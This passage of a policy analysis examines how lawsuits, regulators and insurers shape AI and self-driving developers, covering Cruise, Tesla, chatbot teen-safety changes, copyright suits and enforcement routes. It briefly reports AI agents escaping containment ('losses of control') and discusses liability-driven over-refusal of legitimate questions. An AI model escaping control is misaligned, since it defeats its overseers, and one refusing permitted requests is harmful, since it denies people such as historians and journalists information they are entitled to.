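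The three penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, so the penalties equal roughly seven hours of losses. The injured woman reportedly received at least $8 million in a settlement. Losing the permits cost far more than either sum because it halted the business in its most important city.

### Tesla: a jury divides the blame

In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to find it while his Tesla was using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic braking, and he admitted fault.

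On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla partly liable for a defective design and for failing to warn. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't built for, monitored their attention poorly and encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the blame, making its share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

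Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal. It also argued that a pretrial agreement limits the punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to around $170 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, which left the dispute to the federal appeals court.

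Tesla's annual revenue is close to $100 billion, so it takes in $243 million in less than a day. The verdict did not require it to change or withdraw any cars. As with the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google, the larger threat comes from other plaintiffs, and Tesla settled several Autopilot cases in the following months.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles separately accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed in December 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department instead gave the company time to correct its advertising, and announced in February 2026 that Tesla had done so. Tesla thus changed its wording under a threat to sales in its largest American market, more than three years after the accusation, but it could do so without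 changing the software.

### Permits and payments

| Enforcer | What it acted against | Time after the crash | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's governor, Uber | The crash | 8 days | Barred Uber's test cars from the state's roads |
| Arizona prosecutors, Uber's driver | The driver's inattention | 5 years to the plea | Probation for the driver |
| California vehicle regulator, Cruise | Unsafe design and concealment | 22 days | Barred driverless cars from the state's roads |
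| Federal safety agency, Cruise | Incomplete reports | 12 months | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors, Cruise | A false report | 13 months | $500,000 and three years of conditions |
| Miami jury, Tesla | Design and lack of warnings | 6 years | $243 million, which Tesla disputes |
| California vehicle regulator, Tesla | Marketing | Not tied to one crash | New wording in advertisements |

Only the suspensions forced cars off the road. Both came within a month, from authorities that controlled access to public roads and didn't have to prove a crime or a defect first. The jury in Miami examined Tesla's design more thoroughly than any other enforcer did, but only six years later, after the company had updated the software many times. Prosecutors looked at the narrowest question, whether Cruise had reported its crash honestly. Their case gives companies a strong reason to be truthful about crashes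 but no direct reason to prevent them, although honest reports help regulators do so.

The three crashes differ too much to rank the enforcers from the table. Uber's car had a paid supervisor, Cruise's had nobody, and Tesla's had a customer who was legally the driver. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the dragging at once, so we can't tell from the suspension what the regulator would have done about the crash alone. The legal reasons for quitting are also hard to separate from the business ones, since both Uber and General Motors were losing a lot of money on self-driving cars before they gave up.

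California's regulator can suspend a carmaker's permit and take its driverless cars off the road within hours, and the carmaker must report a crash within days. xAI needed no one's permission to add Grok's "Edit Image" button. The closest equivalents to a permit suspension were the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, which worked quickly but also cut off harmless uses of Grok, and the Amsterdam injunction, which targeted the dangerous function but took 87 days. The EU's AI Office gained the power to restrict a model only in August 2026, seven months after the images appeared.

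## What developers changed after legal action

xAI tightened Grok's filters within weeks, under pressure from enforcers on three continents. Chatbot companies changed their treatment of teenagers and violent users more slowly, over about two years, so each change can be set beside the legal event that preceded it.

### Two years of changes

| Date | Change | Legal event before it | Interval | Reason the company gave |
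|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI limits sexual chats with minors | *Garcia* suit | Same day | Continuing safety work |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls | *Raine* suit | Same day | "Recent heartbreaking cases" |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine* suit | 34 days | Helping families |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | *Garcia* suit | 13 months | News reports and regulators' questions |
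| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages | Seven suits of November 2025 | 75 days | Protecting teenagers, and treating adults as adults |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI promises Canada closer contact with its police | None; ministers had met the company | 2 days | The Tumbler Ridge shooting |
| 28 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its policy on violent users | Florida's criminal investigation | 7 days | Attacks in general |
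| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's civil suit | 78 days | Learning and safety |
| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces limits on answers about weapons and past attacks | Eight state suits | 16 days | Preventing violence |

The shortest intervals between a lawsuit and a change are the least informative about whether the suit caused the change. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company announced its first limits on the day Megan Garcia sued, but such features take more than a day to design. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) appeared the day the Raines sued. It said the company had planned to publish after its next major update but had decided not to wait. The suits and the news coverage probably led the companies to speed up announcements of work already under way.

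The parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is off and receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. The teenager has to agree to the link, and a teenager who hides his conversations from his parents is unlikely to do so. A teenager who does agree can later undo the link, but the parent then gets a notice.

Age prediction fills part of that gap. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates a user's age from signals such as the times of day when the account is active, and applies the teenage settings when the estimate is uncertain. ChatGPT for Teens then makes stricter settings the default. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules cover several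 of the defects that the families allege, but the announcement mentions no lawsuit.

Character.AI made a larger concession with its ban for under-18s, who made up about 10 per cent of its 20 million users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Australia's eSafety Commissioner gives the same starting date for the ban, so it also applied to children far outside Florida, where Garcia had sued.

Companies have a legal reason not to say that a lawsuit prompted a product improvement. In federal court, a plaintiff can't use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective. California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, reasoning that a mass manufacturer would fix its product anyway to avoid more suits. The Raines may therefore be able to show a jury the parental controls as evidence that a safer ChatGPT was feasible.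 OpenAI also uses the changes in its defence. When eight states sued in October 2026, it replied that ChatGPT had age-specific protections that many other AI products lack (Stanciuc, 2026, *Eight US states sue OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT harms children*).

OpenAI's main change to its policy on reporting threats came before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, if the company's account is right. In June 2025 it closed the account of the person who later killed eight people there, but it didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible or imminent planning", Global News reported. Two weeks after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, a vice-president of the company, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to mention a target, means and time, and that it would now report the same account (O'Leary, 2026). The further promises in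 the letter followed a threat of legislation rather than a lawsuit, according to The Logic.

### Do the changes work?

The most thorough public test comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Its staff tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that the chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other safeguards failed and some had worsened. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

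The parental alerts did particularly badly. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert. Conversations of up to an hour on other accounts also triggered none. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the system sent two alerts across 450 prompts and that OpenAI disputes the findings. A conversation about suicide plans plainly called for an alert, but two out of 450 isn't a detection rate, because one conversation contains many prompts and not every prompt warranted one.

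Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, which could influence its judgment. But it did not start out hostile to OpenAI, having helped the company develop the 2025 controls, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). Its tests measure what the chatbot writes and whether alerts arrive. Nobody has published a measurement of whether fewer teenagers come to harm.

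There is even less evidence about Character.AI's ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would check ages. If the checks are weak, the ban may mostly remove children who give their real age.

### Why the dates don't settle the cause

The Raines' lawsuit was one of several pressures on OpenAI in the five weeks around the launch of its parental controls. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children. California and Delaware sent their own warning on 5 September. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies on 11 September, while California's legislature was passing its chatbot statute. On 16 September, Matthew Raine testified in the US Senate and OpenAI announced that it was working on age prediction. Newspapers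 covered all of these events, and any of them could have influenced the company.

State attorneys general may have influenced OpenAI's parental controls more than the family's suit did. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) credits only two officials by office, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have tried to block OpenAI's restructuring at the time. A company has good reason to flatter officials whose consent it needs, so the credit proves little about who influenced the design, but it is consistent with the view that OpenAI paid most attention to the enforcers with the most immediate power over it.

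Age prediction also has a commercial explanation. According to *OpenAI rolls out age checks ahead of ChatGPT adult mode* (Salivio, 2026), OpenAI was planning a mode with adult content, which requires some way to keep children out. And Character.AI announced its ban one day after two senators announced action on chatbots and minors.

As a rough comparison, two developers that weren't defendants in the early suicide cases also restricted their chatbots. Anthropic has required users of its chatbot Claude to be adults since 2023, before any family had sued a chatbot company. Meta announced in August 2025 that it would stop its chatbots discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, two weeks after Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed them to flirt with children.

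That doesn't show that the lawsuits had no effect. Anthropic and Meta could read the complaints against their rivals and act to avoid being sued themselves. If they did, comparing companies that were sued with companies that weren't understates what the lawsuits achieved. Meta was also preparing for trials over social media. The comparison has been even harder since November 2026, at least for AI agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants.

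### Small aircraft and medical implants

Economists have better evidence from products where the law changed abruptly for some cases but not others. In 1994 the US Congress ended most liability of small-aircraft makers for planes more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared accidents before and after aircraft passed that age. Accidents fell by about 14 per cent, though they should have risen if liability makes products safer.

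Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall to owners and pilots, who knew that they or their families could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer. They flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired some old planes. The study can't show how liability affects the design of new aircraft, because every plane affected was already 18 years old, and manufacturers stayed liable for younger ones.

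The result applies to AI only where users can control the risk. A hospital that can't sue a developer may check a model's advice more carefully, but a depressed 15-year-old won't become a more careful user just because Congress has changed his parents' right to sue. But the same mechanism could make parental alerts harmful if parents who trust them watch their children less closely.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines suppliers of materials for medical implants. In the 1980s the small company Vitek sold Teflon-coated jaw implants that broke down in patients' bodies. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. Litigation over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers,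 and several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36 per cent relative to the others, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers didn't change significantly. Implants were a tiny market for the suppliers, so they lost little by leaving it, and implant makers bore most of the loss. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of such materials.

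A start-up that builds a therapy app on another company's model is in a similar position to an implant maker. If the start-up can't pay damages, families will sue the model's developer, which may earn too little from therapy apps to accept the risk. But the developer has far more power to prevent harm than DuPont did, because it shapes nearly everything the app tells a patient, while DuPont sold an inert material. Patent counts also don't measure safety, and some of the implants that were never invented might have been as bad as Vitek's.

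### When safety research becomes evidence

Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating risks applies to California's case against OpenAI. The California Attorney General says the company admitted more than 80 losses of control to his office. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27, or about a third, if both figures use the same definition and cover the same period. According to Boone, OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the Hugging Face attack, including technical and independent reports.

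The gap is a strong argument for compelled disclosure. Outsiders can't judge whether containment is improving if a company chooses which failures to publish, and the larger number came out only after the state began investigating. California's SB 53 wouldn't have required that disclosure, because it counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured.

The same figures could lead another developer to keep fewer records. OpenAI could admit to 80 incidents because somebody had counted them. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's own published safety reports. A deception claim depends on a difference between what a company says and what its records show, which the company can remove by publishing more or recording less.

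Suppose a study costs a developer $1 million and has an even chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost $2 million and save $8 million in future damages, so the study is worth $2 million to the developer on average. But if plaintiffs injured before the repair could use the study's finding to win another $5 million, the developer would lose $500,000 on average. It would then be better off not running the study, although the study would have made its product safer.

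Evidence from Meta suggests this concern is realistic. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after a whistleblower leaked internal studies in 2021, the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. The following month a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that legal privilege didn't protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said these were routine discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling concerned what evidence the District of Columbia could use in its lawsuit and didn't decide whether Meta was liable.

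Other industries have found ways to get honest reports. An American pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA within ten days usually escapes a penalty. Plaintiffs in damages suits can't use the official accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, though they can still prove the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could require developers to record and report every loss of control while limiting the use of the reports in court. Victims would lose some evidence, and the rule would protect reckless companies as well as candid ones, but the present arrangement is worse because it rewards companies for not knowing about these incidents.

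### More refusals and more surveillance

A developer can reduce its legal risk by refusing more questions. Someone who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice may have a claim, but a historian whose question it refuses almost never does. In a parallel case from medicine, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) compared elderly heart patients in states that had limited malpractice liability with those elsewhere. Where the limits applied, hospital spending fell by 5 to 9 per cent with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to provide care that cost money without helping patients.

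OpenAI's October 2026 limits carry a similar risk. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That will hinder some would-be attackers, but also journalists and people who study how to prevent attacks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that teenagers will lose practical details about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. Age prediction will also make errors. If it mistook 1 per cent of 800 million users for minors, eight million adults would have to send in a selfie or use the version of ChatGPT meant for teenagers.

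OpenAI has increased its monitoring of users, even though liability gives developers a reason not to monitor them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated scanning of conversations, review by trained staff and reports to the police when a threat seems imminent and credible. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI could no longer convincingly claim ignorance as a defence, because it already scanned its users' chats.

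OpenAI made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Governments had made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts in the previous six months, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI has more than 800 million users, so the referrals affect fewer than one in four million a quarter, and a typical user has little to fear from them. But the company published no earlier figure and didn't say how many referrals concerned a real danger. The number also doesn't measure the effect on people who stop confiding in a chatbot because staff might read the conversation. Many users were furious when OpenAI first described the practice in 2025, Al-Sibai reported.

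Anthropic has also reported a user to the police. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, a woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. If courts hold developers liable for threats they miss but not for needless reports, developers will have a strong incentive to report too much.

### Insurance

A verdict against one company can raise costs for others through their insurance premiums. Suppose an insurer estimates that a company running a chatbot has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $6 million case, the size of the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the company would pay $60,000 a year. If the insurer raises its estimate to 3 per cent after that verdict, the premium rises to $180,000. The company could then save $90,000 a year by showing that its safeguards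 halve the risk, even if it has never been sued.

This works well if the losses are independent. At the original 1 per cent, the insurer expects two claims a year and would see more than six claims, or $36 million in losses, in fewer than one year in 200. But if all 200 chatbots run on the same model, one flaw could produce 200 claims at once, costing $1.2 billion, even though the average loss is unchanged.

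Insurers have started to withdraw cover for AI risks. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general-liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions then. The newspaper had earlier reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which equals about two days of its current revenue.

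An insurance exclusion may even give a company as large as OpenAI more reason to be careful, because the company must pay for its own mistakes. A small company without cover may go bankrupt, and it no longer has a premium from which to judge its risk beforehand. Its customers may refuse to buy, or it may ask the model's developer to agree to pay any damages, which brings back the problem that drove DuPont out of implants.

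Exclusions could also lead to better insurance. Under a general policy that covers AI without mentioning it, careful and careless companies pay much the same. When insurers removed data breaches from general policies, a separate market for cyber insurance grew, and many cyber insurers now require basic precautions such as two-step logins. Some firms already sell separate AI cover after testing the customer's system. But to set prices, they need to know how often claims succeed and how much they cost. No jury has yet set damages for a death blamed on a chatbot, and the *Garcia* settlement, which might have given insurers their first figure, is private.

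## Whether separate cases add up to consistent rules

An insurer pricing AI liability or a developer planning its next model has to infer a rule from cases that different people brought in different courts. The American copyright suits give the best indication of whether such cases converge, because they have gone further than the suits over suicides and escaped agents.

### What pulls cases together

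In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart that AI companies' use of books to train models was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Neither ruling binds a court in New York. But in September 2026, OpenAI cited two recent Californian decisions when it asked a New York judge to decide a suit by The New York Times and other publishers without a trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

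The two San Francisco judges both ruled for the developer on training, but for different reasons. William Alsup, who had the case against Anthropic, found the training transformative enough to be lawful. Vince Chhabria, who had the case against Meta, thought training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. He ruled for Meta mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of that.

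Courts that follow precedent can also extend a rule further than the facts justify. Solow-Niederman calls this path dependence. Her example is Thomson Reuters' suit against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. Chelle and Ahmad record that the court rejected Ross's fair-use defence. A later judge might apply that ruling to a chatbot that works quite differently. Similarly, one appeals court interpreted Section 230 broadly in a 1997 case against AOL, and judges have largely followed that interpretation since.

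Consolidating cases makes rulings consistent faster than precedent does. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, so one judge will decide a question that several judges might have answered differently. Courts usually hear only from the parties in private litigation, but *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including librarians, screenwriters and investors. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation told him training was probably fair use but reproducing web pages in answers probably was not.

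State enforcers converge without any ruling, by copying each other's complaints and settling together, though copied complaints don't guarantee matching judgments.

A judge deciding what a reasonable developer would have done may also look to technical standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Texas's 2025 AI statute makes following the framework part of a defence. But courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing two barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though most tugs had none.

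### What pulls them apart

A judge sees one vivid dispute but writes a rule that will govern thousands of others. Solow-Niederman takes this worry from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 2006 article *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* and applies it to Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty's complaint sets one of its football photographs beside a generated picture in which a player's leg bends unnaturally and a blurred Getty watermark appears. The picture's ugliness has little to do with copyright, and the watermark matters mainly to a separate trademark claim, but both could sway a judge whose ruling then applies to every image generator.

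Her best answer to this worry is that concrete facts also keep a judge from speculating. A court that knows what one user typed and what the model replied can write a more precise rule than a legislature imagining future harms. To limit the damage from odd facts, she recommends narrow first rulings and suits by a wider range of people, since well-resourced authors and companies brought many of the early suits. She doesn't dwell on the fact that other developers learn less from narrow rulings. Courts make fewer mistakes this way, but the law takes longer to become predictable.

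Plaintiffs have some choice of court, and Chelle and Ahmad find that most of the major AI suits are in California and New York. This concentration might make rulings more consistent, but Solow-Niederman fears that an early mistake in one district can become the rule for the whole country before another court has tried an alternative. Consolidating cases carries the same risk.

Settlements end cases before they produce a rule. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books, but not that it could download millions of pirated copies and keep them in a library. US copyright law allows a jury to award between $750 and $150,000 per work, so Anthropic faced damages of $360 million to $72 billion for the roughly 480,000 works in the case. It settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Other developers learned that they should buy their books, but not whether Alsup was right about training,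 because no appeals court will review his ruling in that case.

Elections are another source of variation. Voters choose the attorney general in 43 states, and a candidate gains more from suing a famous company over a death in the news than from pursuing an obscure one over a worse risk. Legislators have the same incentive, and an elected enforcer at least answers to the public while Congress does nothing. Federal and state governments can also treat the same company differently. In the same autumn that nine states sued OpenAI, the US Justice Department supported it and Microsoft on fair use, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

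### Keep the chats or delete them

A developer can also face requirements from two legal systems that are hard to meet at the same time. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days, and the GDPR gives people in Europe the right to have their data erased. But a company in an American lawsuit must keep documents that might be evidence. The New York Times and other publishers suspected that some users had used ChatGPT to get articles without paying and then deleted the chats.

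In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages the evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked instead whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them. She still had no clear answer by May, when she ordered OpenAI to keep all the output it would otherwise delete, even where "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require deletion (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

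In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people. In a June filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that nobody had produced evidence that deleted chats contained more newspaper text than the tens of billions of chats it already kept. Stein refused to lift the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

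It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke European law by obeying the American court order to keep deleted chats. The GDPR lets a company keep data that it needs for legal claims, but a European regulator might doubt that a dispute over newspaper articles required OpenAI to keep deleted chats about illnesses and marriages. The American order is not enough by itself, because the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or member-state law. American courts have relied since 1987 on a Supreme Court decision that foreign law does not stop them from ordering a company to produce evidence. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI avoided the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, saying that it was complying "because we must follow the law".

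The two sides ended most of the conflict by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September 2025, after 136 days. It also excluded the saved chats of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* attributes that exclusion to privacy compliance. But the conflict remains for accounts linked to almost 90 web domains, including British and Spanish sites, because OpenAI agreed to keep saving their chats wherever the users were.

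The publishers also asked for chats, first 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and later 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the 20 million and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce them all, because chats without any newspaper text could still bear on fair use, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the smaller number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use them. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs that predate its filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

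OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That is about one in 830,000, a rate low enough that the chats OpenAI had fought to withhold became evidence in its favour. However, OpenAI is a defendant and did the count itself, and the chats from before the filter may contain copies at a higher rate.

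In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, faults OpenAI for storing so much data, arguing that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect it. Collecting less would reduce a developer's exposure, since the order to preserve chats had no effect on business customers whose conversations OpenAI never stores. But the Raines can show what ChatGPT told their son only because a record survived, and OpenAI could identify the suspected Florida State gunman's account after the shooting only because it still had the account. Privacy law favours keeping chats briefly, while families and police need them later, and no court or agency is responsible for choosing a retention period that suits both.

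### Investment moves faster than the docket

The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that courts are so slow that investment settles the question before they rule. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and by May 2026 the case had over 1,300 docket entries but no ruling on fair use. In the first months of 2026, the docket grew by 184 entries while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which became entry 1,496 on 4 September, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to decide the case. He had not ruled by mid-November.

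Companies invest on the assumption that training is lawful, so a ruling against them would be more disruptive every year. Wilf-Townsend compares the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to the economy of Sweden. A judge who could plausibly rule either way will hesitate to seriously damage an industry of that size. Alsup's ruling fits this argument because he found Anthropic liable for piracy without finding the training itself unlawful.

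The argument is much weaker for safety. A ruling that training on books was illegal would put every large developer in trouble, whereas a ruling that a chatbot must respond differently to a suicidal teenager would require changes to a product that developers already update every few months. Judges have little reason to fear the economic effects of the safety ruling, so delay doesn't necessarily make it more favourable to the industry. Wilf-Townsend also accepts that delay can make companies too cautious. A hospital that doesn't know who would pay for an AI's mistake may avoid a tool that would help its patients.

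### The case against regulation by lawsuit

In *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes litigation more broadly. It estimates that lawyers and administration consume 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the tort system, well above the estimates of half or more that Shavell cites. It argues that the claims that reach judgment are unrepresentative, that guidance arrives after the technology has changed, and that only the largest companies can afford to wait for it. R Street prefers disclosure in proportion to risk, standards written by industry, supervised trials of new products, and cheap ways to resolve common disputes.

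The objection that separate cases give developers little guidance is the hardest to answer, because some settlements, such as the one in *Garcia*, are confidential. But R Street's plan would still rely on general consumer-protection law for problems that its other measures miss. The eight states are using those same laws against OpenAI, so the plan would leave much of the same uncertainty. A voluntary standard also does little about a developer that ignores it.

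Goldberg and Hansen wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. They accept claims by injured people and enforcement by attorneys general, but oppose new statutes that would let private lawyers collect penalties when nobody was hurt. Their main example is a federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows penalties of up to $1,500 per message and produced 2,788 cases in 2024, 67 per cent more than the year before. They argue that public enforcers can give a company the chance to fix an honest mistake, while a lawyer working for profit has no reason to.

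Clearview AI is the best counterexample, because private plaintiffs got more from it than European regulators did, under an Illinois statute that doesn't require them to prove injury beyond the violation itself. Federal courts are stricter. Goldberg and Hansen quote the Supreme Court's example of a woman who drives near a reckless driver but gets home safely, and so has no grounds to sue. Likewise, a person who was endangered but not harmed by an escaped AI agent could not claim damages in federal court, which leaves near misses mostly to governments and state courts.

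The legal scholar Douglas Kysar defends tort law on different grounds. In a 2018 article that Solow-Niederman quotes, he argues that a lawsuit, even if the plaintiff loses, makes private suffering visible as a public problem and signals to other branches of government that they should act. Later events give his argument some support. New Mexico's Department of Justice asked for a statute on age checks after its victory over Meta, and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate three weeks after suing OpenAI.

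But legislators may respond to lawsuits by protecting the defendants. Congress passed Section 230 after early rulings on whether online services were liable for their users' posts, and Congress also shielded suppliers of implant materials after the suits against DuPont. Lawsuits also provide a much clearer signal about a harm such as a teenager's death than about a weakness in containment that has not yet hurt anyone.

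### Five questions for each route

| Route | Can a developer predict it? | Does it punish what causes the harm? | Is the penalty in proportion? | Are the demands compatible? | Does it come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | Partly: removing safeguards or lying is plainly risky, but the law on accomplices fits chatbots badly. | Rarely: it punishes bad intent and false reports more easily than weak safeguards. | No: Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, while an indictment alone ruined Arthur Andersen. | Partly: countries disagree about whose guilty mind counts. | Rarely: Telegram changed within a month of an arrest, but a verdict takes years. |
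| Private damages suit | Hardly: no jury has yet ruled on a death blamed on a chatbot. | Often: families directly challenge flattery, memory and missing safeguards. | Partly: compensation follows the injury, but many victims never sue. | Partly: discovery can require data that privacy law says to delete. | Rarely: Tesla's verdict came six years after the crash. |
| Civil suit by a government | Hardly: a judge decides afterwards what was "unfair" or a nuisance. | Partly: most states attack OpenAI's promises, while California also attacks its containment. | No: the maximum depends on what the court counts as one violation. | Poorly: ten states are suing OpenAI without a shared judge. | Sometimes: an injunction can be quick, but Florida was still waiting in December. |
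| Case decision by a regulator | Partly: European authorities share guidelines but apply them differently. | Partly: privacy law covers data and age checks better than dangerous advice. | Unevenly: Luka's fine was 32 times that of Character Technologies. | Partly: a lead authority helps if the company has one. | Often: an urgent order stopped ChatGPT in Italy ten days after a leak. |
| Advance rule | Mostly: the text is public, though dates move and some terms are vague. | Partly: California punishes a broken safety framework but allows a weak one. | Unevenly: EU fines rise with turnover, while California's stop at $1 million per violation. | Mostly: one text binds everyone it covers, but jurisdictions still differ. | Sometimes: it can apply before harm, but the AI Act took five years to become enforceable against model developers. |

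Separate cases are least reliable at keeping penalties in proportion to harm. A developer facing several kinds of legal action at once can't assume that one penalty will reduce another, so the total after a scandal may be far too high, while a harm that nobody noticed may bring no penalty at all.

### Four repairs

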